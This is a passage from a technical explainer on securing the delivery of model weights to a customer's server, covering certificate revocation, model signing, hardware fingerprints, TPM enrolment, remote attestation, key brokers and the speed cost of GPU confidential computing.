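If the hospital notices the theft, it can ask the authority to revoke the certificate before it expires. The authority then adds it to a published list of revoked certificates, or reports it as revoked when someone asks. In TLS 1.3, a server can send a recent status report from the authority with its certificate, and can ask the client to do the same.

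Revocation has no effect on a service that doesn't check for it. Campbell and colleagues let each token service decide whether and how to check. When a developer has one stolen customer key to deal with, blocking the hospital's old certificate directly is simpler.

Recovery is harder when the authority's own key leaks, because whoever has it can make certificates in any name the authority may certify. This became a concern in October 2026 at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites* (Geller, 2026) reported that the major browsers blocked eMudhra's certificates to prevent misuse. In November, eMudhra revoked eight more authority certificates that it had previously declared unaffected. According to *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (The Hacker News, 2026), eMudhra had found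 that one of its scripts exposed private keys in a computer's memory during a transfer involving a hardware security module, a device meant to prevent such exposure.

A download program has its own list of trusted authorities, so blocking an authority in browsers doesn't protect it. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) reported that the maintainers of the programming language Go released an urgent update on October 20 to block eight intermediate authority keys. A program written in Go normally gets such a fix only when someone rebuilds it with the new version, so an old download program could keep accepting those keys for years.

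### Certificates for the wrong party

A certificate authority can certify the wrong applicant even when its keys are secure. For ordinary website certificates, authorities mostly check that the applicant controls the domain name, and a hijacker may be able to pass that check. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that hackers had hijacked three country-code domains (countries' two-letter endings) and obtained counterfeit certificates for major services.

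The developer can largely avoid this risk when it checks its customers' certificates. Campbell and colleagues recommend that a service accept only a few authorities whose rules it has examined, because otherwise an attacker could get a certificate in the hospital's name from another authority. If the developer accepted only an authority that it runs itself, a counterfeit from a public authority could not be used to download models. The hospital is more exposed if it relies on public authorities to recognise the developer's website, because an impostor with a counterfeit certificate could send it a doctored model.

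In November 2026 DigiCert, another large certificate authority, reported a data breach but said that the intruders couldn't issue certificates and didn't take customers' login credentials. *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026) describes an internal business system that DigiCert moved out of a restricted network in February 2025, which left it reachable from the internet. DigiCert began to identify the problem on June 21, 2026, an outsider accessed the system's database from June 27, and DigiCert fixed the problem by July 2.

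They did get access to customers' names and contact details, and to documents such as passports, driving licences and utility bills. These could conceivably help someone impersonate a customer when applying for a certificate, although DigiCert knew of no misuse.

### An intruder on the right machine

None of these measures stops an intruder who controls the hospital's server and uses its key there, even if the key is in a security chip. Fett and colleagues note that malicious code can make the client sign new proofs as long as the client is online, and can use those proofs from another device. They consider it essential to prevent untrusted code from running on the client, even with DPoP.

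Mutual TLS has a similar limit, since the intruder can use the hospital's own download program to get the file. The developer can still restrict which files can be downloaded under the hospital's identity, and notice if the same model is downloaded twice in a night.

### Signing the model

Developers also sign model files. The developer hashes the model, signs the hash and publishes the signature. The hospital hashes the file it received and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed even one weight, the check fails. The check also works on a copy from a mirror site or a USB stick, which a secure connection to the developer would not protect.

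*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) names the OpenSSF Model Signing specification as one industry effort to standardise model signing. Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, so the hospital's 140 GB would take about 1.4 times as long. A company that checks dozens of model variants a day can spend hours of computing time on hashing. The file could also change after the check but before the graphics processor (GPU) loads it. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU itself, which they say cuts signing time from minutes to seconds.

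One design uses a tree of hashes. If the developer divides the model into 1,024 blocks, it hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs over ten rounds until one hash remains. When one block changes, the developer recomputes that block's hash and the ten above it, without rehashing the other 1,023 blocks. This saves a lot of work when an update changes only part of a model.

Model signing certifies where a file came from but does not identify who downloads it, because the signature is the same for everyone and anyone with the developer's public key can check it. A thief who copies a model can run the same check to confirm that the stolen copy is genuine.

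## Hardware fingerprints and device keys

A client certificate doesn't identify a particular machine if someone can copy its private key to another one. A developer that wants its model to reach only the hospital's server therefore needs something tied to that server's hardware.

People use the term "hardware fingerprint" for three things: identifiers that software reads, such as serial numbers; physical traits that software measures, such as small differences in speed between chips; and secret keys that sign challenges from inside a chip. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising computers by their processors, evaluates fingerprints by uniqueness (how unlikely two devices are to share one) and stability (how well a fingerprint withstands time and interference). Access control also depends on how easily someone can copy the fingerprint, and the device's owner may care about privacy.

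| | Identifier that software reads | Measured trait | Key that signs challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Usually unique when it leaves the factory | May single out one chip, or only a model | Two random keys will practically never match |
| Stability | Constant until someone changes it | Varies between readings, and with heat, load and wear | Exact until someone resets or replaces the chip |
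| Copying | Easy | Building a matching chip is hard, but recording or predicting its answers may not be | Hard without a physical attack on the chip |
| Privacy | Any program that can read it can recognise the device | Software may measure it without the owner's knowledge | Identifies the device reliably, but the owner can limit who gets an answer |

### Why a serial number is only a claim

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes standards for security chips. Its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) explains that devices often start out identical and receive a serial number or network address during manufacturing. Many devices simply store this identifier in flash memory, where a user or hacker can change or copy it.

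When the hospital's server reports its serial number, it sends the developer's system a short piece of text, and the contractor's laptop can send the same text. The developer can look up the number in its sales records, but this only confirms that the hospital owns the server with that number. It doesn't show which machine sent the message.

A signed nonce is better evidence, because the laptop can't produce one without the private key. But the signature identifies the machine only if the key can't leave its chip and somebody has reliably recorded which machine contains that chip.

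A manufacturer can do some of this recording at the factory. The Trusted Computing Group describes a device certificate that works as a cryptographic version of the serial number plate. It contains the model name, the serial number and a public key, all signed by the manufacturer. The serial number itself is unchanged, but the server can now prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate.

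### Chips that nobody can build twice

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns small manufacturing differences into a repeatable answer. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses ring oscillators, which are loops of components whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. All the loops have the same design, but some switch slightly faster than others. Each challenge is a choice of two loops, and the answer is 1 or 0 depending on which is faster. Repeating this for 128 pairs gives a 128-bit response.

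Other PUFs use memory cells or delays in wires. In each case, a chip should give nearly the same response each time it receives the same challenge, and another chip should give a very different response. Even the manufacturer can't deliberately make two chips that match.

To use a PUF for authentication, the developer would send the hospital's chip a set of challenges and record the responses before the chip goes into service. Later, the developer sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the recorded one. The developer should use each challenge only once, because an eavesdropper could replay the response. At one a day, a thousand recorded challenges would last less than three years.

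An attacker may also be able to predict responses without having the chip. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues say that most PUFs proposed so far are vulnerable to machine learning, because an attacker who collects enough challenges and responses can train a program to imitate the chip. The developer can't distinguish this imitation from the real chip, although even the manufacturer can't make a physical copy.

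PUFs can also produce secret keys. The circuit corrects the errors in its response and turns the result into a key, which exists only while the device is running. The device can then sign challenges as it would with any other key. (Some designs use such a fingerprint to unlock a model's weights.)

### Matching a noisy fingerprint

Suppose the developer has one 128-bit response on record and accepts a new response if 32 or fewer bits differ. The hospital's chip gets each bit wrong 10% of the time, a random other chip differs from the record on each bit 50% of the time, and the bits are independent. *Arbiter PUF* (2025) defines reliability as 100% minus the average share of wrong bits, so the hospital's chip is 90% reliable.

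On average, 12.8 bits differ for the hospital's chip and 64 for a random one. The probability that exactly k bits differ is

C(128, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(128 − k)

where p is the chance that any one bit differs and C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 128.

The developer wrongly rejects the hospital's chip if 33 or more bits differ. Adding up the formula for k = 33 to 128, with p = 0.1, gives a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.6 million. If the server checks in once an hour, the developer will wrongly reject it about once every 410 years. The developer wrongly accepts a random chip if 32 or fewer bits differ. Adding up k = 0 to 32, with p = 0.5, gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 156 million.

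Lowering the limit from 32 bits to 31 would make false acceptance about a third as likely and false rejection about three times as likely. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues say that designers often choose the limit at which the two rates are equal. A developer guarding a valuable model might prefer a lower limit, with more false rejections, since a rejected server can try again.

In practice, the bits are often correlated. If loop A is faster than loop B, and B is faster than C, then comparing A with C adds no information. Seventeen loops allow 136 comparisons, each giving one bit, but the loops can be ordered by speed in only about 2⁴⁸ ways, so the 136 bits contain at most about 48 bits of information.

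As a simple case of correlation, suppose every bit has an exact duplicate, so only 64 of the 128 bits are independent. A limit of 32 differing bits then amounts to 16 of the 64 independent bits. The average number of differing bits stays the same, but the number varies more from one reading to the next, so both kinds of error become more common.

| Assumptions | Hospital's chip rejected | Random chip accepted |
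|---|---|---|
| 128 independent bits, 10% error rate | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 156 million |
| 64 independent bits, each duplicated, 10% error rate | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 128 independent bits, 15% error rate | 1 in 950 | 1 in 156 million |

With duplicated bits, the server that checks in every hour would be falsely rejected about once every ten months. The last row shows what could happen if a hot server room raised the chip's error rate from 10% to 15%.

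Some purpose-built circuits are much less noisy than this. *A Self-Regulated and Reconfigurable CMOS Physically Unclonable Function Featuring Zero-Overhead Stabilization* (2021) reports that responses differed by 49.98% between chips and by 0.47% between readings of the same chip. The test covered only ten chips, or 45 pairs, which is too few to confirm an error rate of 1 in 156 million. Rates that low depend on assumptions about the bits, and they apply to a random chip, not to an attacker who has recorded or modelled the right one.

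### Telling identical GPUs apart

The hospital's GPU probably has no PUF that the developer can use, but software can measure differences between GPUs. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) told identical devices apart remotely by timing sequences of drawing operations, with the aim of tracking web users more accurately. *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking, points out that software updates can't remove manufacturing differences, which makes this a lasting privacy problem.

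Some measurements identify only the model of GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding errors in calculations, which are the same on every GPU of a given model. A developer could use these errors to check that a customer has the right model of GPU, but any other GPU of that model would pass too.

A fingerprint can also change when the machine restarts. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) tested approaches based on two earlier studies and found that they recognised a device only until it rebooted.

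Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program makes parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which varies from chip to chip. Each challenge includes a random seed that changes the race, so an answer recorded for one seed doesn't work for another. A single run took about 2.9 seconds and identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

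Tee and Happel intended their method as an alternative to on-chip keys, which someone with physical access to the chip might extract. They have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a GPU quickly enough to answer in its place.

### Topology certificates for rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) addresses a related problem. A customer who rents a GPU may want to know whether it is the advertised model, in the promised place, and still the same card as last week. Some data-centre GPUs have a built-in key for such checks, but on many rented cards customers don't have access to one.

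The program needs no special privileges. A GPU has many processing units, and each one takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. The program makes the units read from memory one at a time, counts the clock cycles and builds a table of delays. It then summarises the table and hashes the summary together with the program's code, its settings and some network measurements. Anyone can check the result without a GPU. No authority signs a topology certificate, so it is not a digital certificate despite its name.

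Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They kept the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. A typical unit's delay varied by only 0.09 cycles, and the correlation with the first table never fell below 0.9997. The fingerprint was stable for six hours, but the test was much shorter than the years a server may stay in use.

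Alpay and Alpay's main identification result is 100% accuracy in telling the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000. These cards have different numbers of processing units (170 and 188), so counting the units would also separate them. The test used only the pattern of delays, which makes it more informative than a count, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish two cards of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that it can.

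*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), another June paper with one of the same authors, provides better evidence. It compared two L40 cards whose average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but whose delay patterns differed enough for a program to tell them apart every time. Testing two cards can't show how often a match would occur among thousands. Load also affected the finer details of the patterns. A program trained to recognise an idle card's individual processing units was right only 8.5% of the time when the card was busy. Retraining it on a busy card raised this to 91.4%.

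The topology tests also separated three generations of hardware. The V100's memory behaved as a single block, while the processing units of the H200 and B200 split into two equal groups with different delays. To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed messages from computers in known places. A message can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the GPU is nearby, but a slow reply proves little because a host can add delay. They placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test with fewer measuring points could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia.

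The method doesn't show what software the GPU is running. Alpay and Alpay describe it as a check for cooperative hosts and consider built-in attestation stronger where it is available. Their experiments didn't include a dishonest host that returned saved or invented timings. A hash shows that nobody has altered the summary since the program made it, but a false summary has a valid hash too. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need a defense against such a host, for example unpredictable challenges like those of Tee and Happel.

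### Trusted Platform Modules

A computer usually keeps its device key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that can generate keys, store them and sign with them. The TPM was traditionally a separate chip on the motherboard but is now often part of the main processor.

Each TPM has an endorsement key. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes it as a key pair that the manufacturer generates in the factory and whose private half never leaves the chip. The manufacturer usually signs a certificate for the public half. strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* prints an example from Intel that names the TPM's maker and model, leaves the subject's name blank, and is valid from September 2019 until 2050.

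Quantum computers may be able to break today's signature and encryption methods before such a certificate expires. MSP Channel's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* reports that the updated TPM standard supports two methods designed to resist quantum attacks, including one for the endorsement key.

Some TPMs are only software. A rented virtual machine may have a virtual TPM, which is no safer than the system that runs it. The Trusted Computing Group advises against pure software TPMs for real security work because anyone who can inspect the program's memory can read the keys.

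### Enrolling the hospital's server

The standard endorsement key can decrypt messages but doesn't sign them. The TPM therefore creates another key to sign challenges, and the developer has to confirm that this new key is in a genuine TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes the usual exchange, which works as follows for the hospital:

1. The server sends the developer its endorsement certificate and the public half of the new signing key.
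2. The developer checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate. It then encrypts a random secret so that only that TPM can decrypt it, and only if the new key is in the same chip.
3. The TPM decrypts the secret, and the server sends it back.
4. The developer issues a certificate for the new key and records it as the hospital's.

When the server later requests the model, the TPM signs a statement containing the developer's nonce, and the developer checks the signature against the key on record. The statement can also report what software the server started. Unlike a PUF's response, the signature is either valid or invalid, so the developer doesn't have to choose how much error to accept.

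The exchange proves that the new key is in a genuine TPM, but that TPM could be in the contractor's laptop. The Trusted Computing Group relies on a separate certificate from the computer's manufacturer to match a TPM to the expected machine. The developer also needs to know that the machine belongs to the hospital, perhaps from a purchase record or a trusted member of the hospital's staff.

Microsoft's *Key Attestation* lists three ways for a Windows server to decide whether to trust a TPM. The server can compare the key with an administrator's list, check the manufacturer's certificate, or accept without proof that the key comes from a TPM. A list suits a developer with a few known customers, because it identifies individual chips. Checking the certificate admits any genuine TPM from that manufacturer, and accepting the key without proof is no better than trusting a serial number.

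Enrolment can also compromise the owner's privacy, because services that see the same endorsement key can tell they are dealing with the same computer. The Trusted Computing Group describes a privacy mode in which the computer sends its own endorsement certificate mixed in with several other genuine ones. The service encrypts the same secret for all of them, so it learns that one of the TPMs answered but not which. This protects the owner of a personal laptop, but it would not work for a developer that must confirm it is delivering model files to one particular server.

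### Repair, replacement and resale

If the motherboard in the hospital's server fails, replacing it may also replace the TPM. The server still has the same disk and owner, but the developer's system does not recognize the new TPM's key and refuses the next update.

Microsoft's Autopilot, which sets up company computers automatically, has caused similar trouble. It recognises each computer by a "hardware hash", which includes motherboard serial numbers and TPM data, according to Patch My PC's *autopilot motherboard replacements deregistration procedure*. Dell's *Deregister Microsoft Autopilot Before Repairing the Motherboard or Replacing the System* warns that the registration stays with the motherboard unless someone cancels it first. If a repairer reuses the board in another company's computer, the new user sees the previous company's login screen.

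Cancelling the registration can be slow. Getac's *Steps / Guides before repair for device registered with Windows Autopilot* calls the problem fairly widespread and says that computer manufacturers can't cancel a registration. Dell's *Replacement Hardware Bound to Windows Autopilot* says that Dell now cancels it for the original boards it replaces under warranty, but Microsoft has to handle computers registered after a repair. In 2023, an administrator on Microsoft's community forum reported that each case took one to four weeks.

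A routine update can change a device's identity. The Trusted Computing Group describes newer TPMs with an endorsement key that changes automatically whenever the chip's software changes. The chip certifies the new key, but a developer that accepts only the old one would lock out customers who install a security update to the chip.

The hospital can avoid some of these delays by enrolling a spare server in advance. The developer needs to be as careful when enrolling a replacement as it was at the first enrolment, because a thief could claim that the hospital's motherboard had failed and ask to register a new key.

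Resale creates the opposite risk, because the old server may still be accepted as the hospital's. Wiping the disk doesn't change the TPM, and even clearing the TPM normally leaves the endorsement key unchanged, although a developer in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Struk (2020) mentions a rare command that does change it. If the model developer's list still includes the old key, the server's buyer could enrol as the hospital.

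The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes a partial solution in a draft specification. The device's owner issues its own certificate for a key that depends partly on the owner's settings. When a new owner changes those settings, the key changes and the old certificate stops working. The certificate works again if someone restores the old settings, so an owner still has to revoke it to cancel it permanently.

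## Releasing a model's decryption key only to a checked machine

A device key helps the developer deliver a model to the right server, but it doesn't protect the file once it is on the hospital's disk. To protect it there, the developer can send the model encrypted and withhold the decryption key until the server proves that it will keep the decrypted weights from everyone, including the hospital's staff.

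If the model is encrypted with AES-256, a standard encryption method, the developer has to guard a 32-byte key, which is about four billion times smaller than the model. The hospital can download the encrypted file from a public website and keep backups anywhere, because no copy will run without the key.

The encrypted file still needs some care. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a security company and the developer of the Claude models warn that a thief could keep the file for years, waiting for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. They also warn against encrypting too much data with one key, which is easy to do with files this large. (AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one go, so the hospital's model would need at least three pieces.)

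The server must decrypt the model before running it, because the computation uses the actual weights. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size. The decrypted weights therefore have to be in the memory of a machine that the hospital owns, where an administrator could normally read them.

### Memory that the owner can't read

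A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one), so existing software can run inside without changes.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each protected virtual machine has its own temporary key, and that the processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back. The rest of the server therefore has access only to encrypted data. The hospital's administrator can still switch the server off, since these systems aren't designed to guarantee that a program keeps running.

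Large models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The main processor needs protection too because, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out, a program running on it handles the weights and the users' text before the GPU does. On an H100, the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights again and puts them in ordinary shared memory, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts them.

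### Attester, verifier and relying party

From a distance, the developer can't tell a protected virtual machine from an ordinary one that claims to be protected. Remote attestation provides signed evidence from the hardware. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a common vocabulary for it, known as the RATS architecture, with three main roles:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here, this is the hospital's server.
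- The verifier checks the evidence against a set of rules and expected values.
- The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. Here, this is the developer, who decides whether to release the key.

In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to an encrypted model already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. The attacker may be the customer.

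The verifier needs information from two other parties, which are often the same company. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the device's signing key. A reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier should expect.

The server's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier to check. Reusing a signed result avoids repeated checks, but the server may have changed since the verifier signed it. For a developer that releases a key only when the server restarts, running a new check each time adds little work.

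One service can be both verifier and relying party. A key broker often fills both roles, checking the evidence and releasing a decryption key only if the evidence meets a set policy.

### One release, step by step

Suppose the hospital's server has an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA GPU, and the developer runs a key broker. The steps below combine Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for releasing keys with the description of Intel's reports in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026).

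1. The server starts a protected virtual machine. The hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then hashes the next one. The server stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software can't change them.
2. The virtual machine contacts the key broker, which replies with a nonce.
3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair. It also asks the GPU for a signed report that includes the nonce.
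4. The virtual machine hashes the nonce, its temporary public key and the GPU's report together, and gives the result to the processor. The processor puts this hash in a report next to the measurements. A separate protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it.
5. The virtual machine sends both reports and the public key to the broker. The broker checks the signatures, follows the certificate chains to Intel and NVIDIA, looks for revoked certificates and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
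6. The broker compares the measurements with its reference values for approved software.
7. The broker applies the developer's policy, which might require a current contract and a server on the hospital's list.
8. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
9. The virtual machine recovers the model's key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

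In practice, the broker often holds a second key that never leaves it. The developer encrypts the model's key with this second key and stores the encrypted key beside the model. In step 8, the virtual machine sends the encrypted key to the broker, which decrypts it. This way, the broker doesn't have to store a separate key for every model.

Legitimate updates change the measurements just as tampering does. If the hospital installs a security patch before the developer has added the new version to the reference values, the broker will not release the key.

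Birkholz and colleagues explain that the nonce proves only that the server signed the evidence after the broker sent the nonce, and that the measurements inside may be much older. If the server measured its software at startup and an intruder changed the running program a week later, a fresh report could still contain the original hashes.

### Why the report has to include the temporary key

If the broker checked the reports and then sent the model's key over whichever connection had delivered them, an intruder could receive the key on an ordinary laptop. The intruder would pass the broker's nonce to a genuine protected machine and forward that machine's reports to the broker. The signatures, measurements and nonce would all be correct, but the reports would describe the protected machine rather than the laptop. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require evidence to be securely tied to the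 environment it describes.

The temporary public key ties the reports to the protected virtual machine. The laptop can still forward the reports, but the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key, held in the virtual machine's memory, can decrypt it. If the intruder substitutes another public key, it won't match the hash that the processor reported. The hospital's ordinary software can therefore carry all the messages between the virtual machine and the broker without gaining access to the model's key.

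A server that produces separate reports for its processor and GPU has a similar problem, because someone could combine the processor's report from one machine with the GPU's report from another. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's report in the data that the processor's report covers, so nobody can replace it later. Their security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU itself.

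### How NVIDIA's GPU attestation works

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of its confidential mode. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers and tests on an H100. (They called an earlier version of their paper *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.)

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key, the device key, into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A GPU with different firmware therefore gets a different attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates lead from the device to NVIDIA's root.

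The verifier gets two of the five certificates from the GPU and the other three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the driver is compromised. It then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

Next, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any value differs, the GPU fails the check.

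In this arrangement, NVIDIA makes the device, certifies its key, supplies the expected values and reports which certificates are still valid. The developer can choose its own policy but has no independent way to find out what the firmware should be.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues describe runs inside the protected virtual machine on the hospital's server. A developer elsewhere can trust its result only if the processor's measurements show that the virtual machine contains the genuine verifier. Otherwise, the key broker has to collect the GPU's report and check it directly, as in the sequence above.

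Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the GPU the host could still read. They read the whole 16 MB region that holds its control registers, 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. Turning confidential mode on cut the number of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error from about 333,000 (7.94%) to 1,042. NVIDIA hasn't publicly explained what most of the registers do, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain why the remaining ones need to stay visible. They tested a single GPU at a time because their system didn't support confidential mode across several.

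### EnclaveX and the administrator inside the virtual machine

Large companies often use Kubernetes to start, stop and move programs across many servers. An administrator can use it to open a command line inside a running virtual machine, which gives access to the machine's memory even when the hardware protects that memory from the server's owner.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attesting the application as well as the virtual machine and the GPU. EnclaveX adds a small module to the virtual machine's operating system, and the processor's measurements cover this module. Once the virtual machine and GPU pass attestation, EnclaveX's key broker gives the module a signing key. The module hashes the AI program, signs the hash and sends it to the broker, which releases the decryption keys to that program only.

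An administrator who opens a command line in the virtual machine is running a different program, which doesn't receive the keys. EnclaveX also turns off the operating system's functions for copying a program's memory, where the administrator could otherwise look for the keys. The broker runs in its own trusted execution environment, and users can verify it through attestation before giving it their policies.

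Schambach and colleagues measured how long attestation takes on a server with an Nvidia H200. Over 100 runs, checking the processor and GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. The total of about 1.18 seconds would be barely noticeable in the hospital's 19-minute download.

A complete check would probably take somewhat longer. The verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delays, and the test application did nothing except exit. The server was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, so the team skipped the standard function that verifies Intel's report. They also skipped GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. The test gives a reasonable idea of how long the check takes, but it doesn't show that the full chain of checks worked on that machine.

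### Where the key broker runs

Anyone who controls the key broker may be able to decrypt the model without attacking the hospital's server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the broker.

The easiest option is to keep the decryption key in a cloud company's own key service, under the developer's account. Some of these services can already check a machine's attestation report before releasing a key. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the release policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the model. The developer also has to trust the cloud company, which controls the machines that hold the key.

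The developer can instead run a broker on its own machine. This keeps the key away from the cloud company, but the developer must write software that protects keys and checks attestation reports. A mistake in those checks could let a malicious program pass. The broker must also be reachable over an outside network.

The third option is to run the broker inside the same trusted execution environment as the model, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations as requiring this for models that need RAND's two highest security levels. This setup is awkward to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage of their own and lose everything when they restart. One solution is to keep the environment running all the time, but that creates other engineering problems.

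Whichever option the developer chooses, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This would suit the hospital on most days, since its server needs the key only at startup. But if the server restarted unexpectedly at night, the hospital would have no model until a person or an automatic process brought the broker back online.

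### How much speed the protection costs

Attestation happens at startup, while encryption between the processor and the GPU continues for as long as the model runs. Schambach and colleagues found that confidential mode cut throughput by 35% to 63% on their H200, with the smallest losses when the GPU handled many requests at once. EnclaveX's checks added no measurable overhead during use.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report much smaller performance losses on the newer B200. They ran each workload on the same server with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers expect small losses, but they also published their unfavourable results.

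| Test | Model and hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, one H200 | 128 tokens in, 128 out; batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3 8B, one B200, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5 72B, one B200, modified software | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out; 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
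| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s, modified software | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, modified software | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, modified software | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out; 32 requests at once | 14% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. The figures for 2,048-token answers come from five runs in each mode, repeated in a second session for the eight-GPU setup. The 14% figure comes from a single run in each mode, and single runs varied by about two percentage points.

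Asad and Grunseid traced most of confidential mode's slowdown on a single GPU to the commands the processor sends it. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model needed about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took only 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode.

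Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling commands and by copying finished tokens in the background while the GPU keeps working. Multiple GPUs also take time to encrypt the data they exchange, and better software can't remove all of that delay. The delay is greatest while the GPUs read the user's prompt. A long answer spreads it over more tokens, which explains why short answers lost 14%.

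The two papers' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. With standard software, Asad and Grunseid also lost more than a third of their throughput, although their hardware was newer. Software probably explains much of the gap, but neither team tested the other's setup. Asad and Grunseid say that NVIDIA reports similarly small losses, but NVIDIA has an interest in low figures because it sells the GPUs.

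The closest match to the hospital's model is Qwen2.5 72B. Asad and Grunseid used a compressed version, so the result may not carry over exactly. Other combinations of prompt and answer length on the same model had a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. At the speeds they measured between processor and GPU, loading the model's 140 GB would take 40 seconds with protection and less than 3 seconds without it. This delay would occur only when the server starts.

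The protection slows training more than it slows answering questions. On eight B200 GPUs, each training step took 11% to 13% longer in two setups and 24% longer in a third, which used lower-precision numbers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or startup time, and they assumed, without testing, that the protection works.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's design

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed hardware checks of this kind as one of six security measures. Unlike a certificate authority's root key, model weights are of little use unless they are on connected machines, so OpenAI wanted protection that would still work if an intruder got into the surrounding servers or storage.

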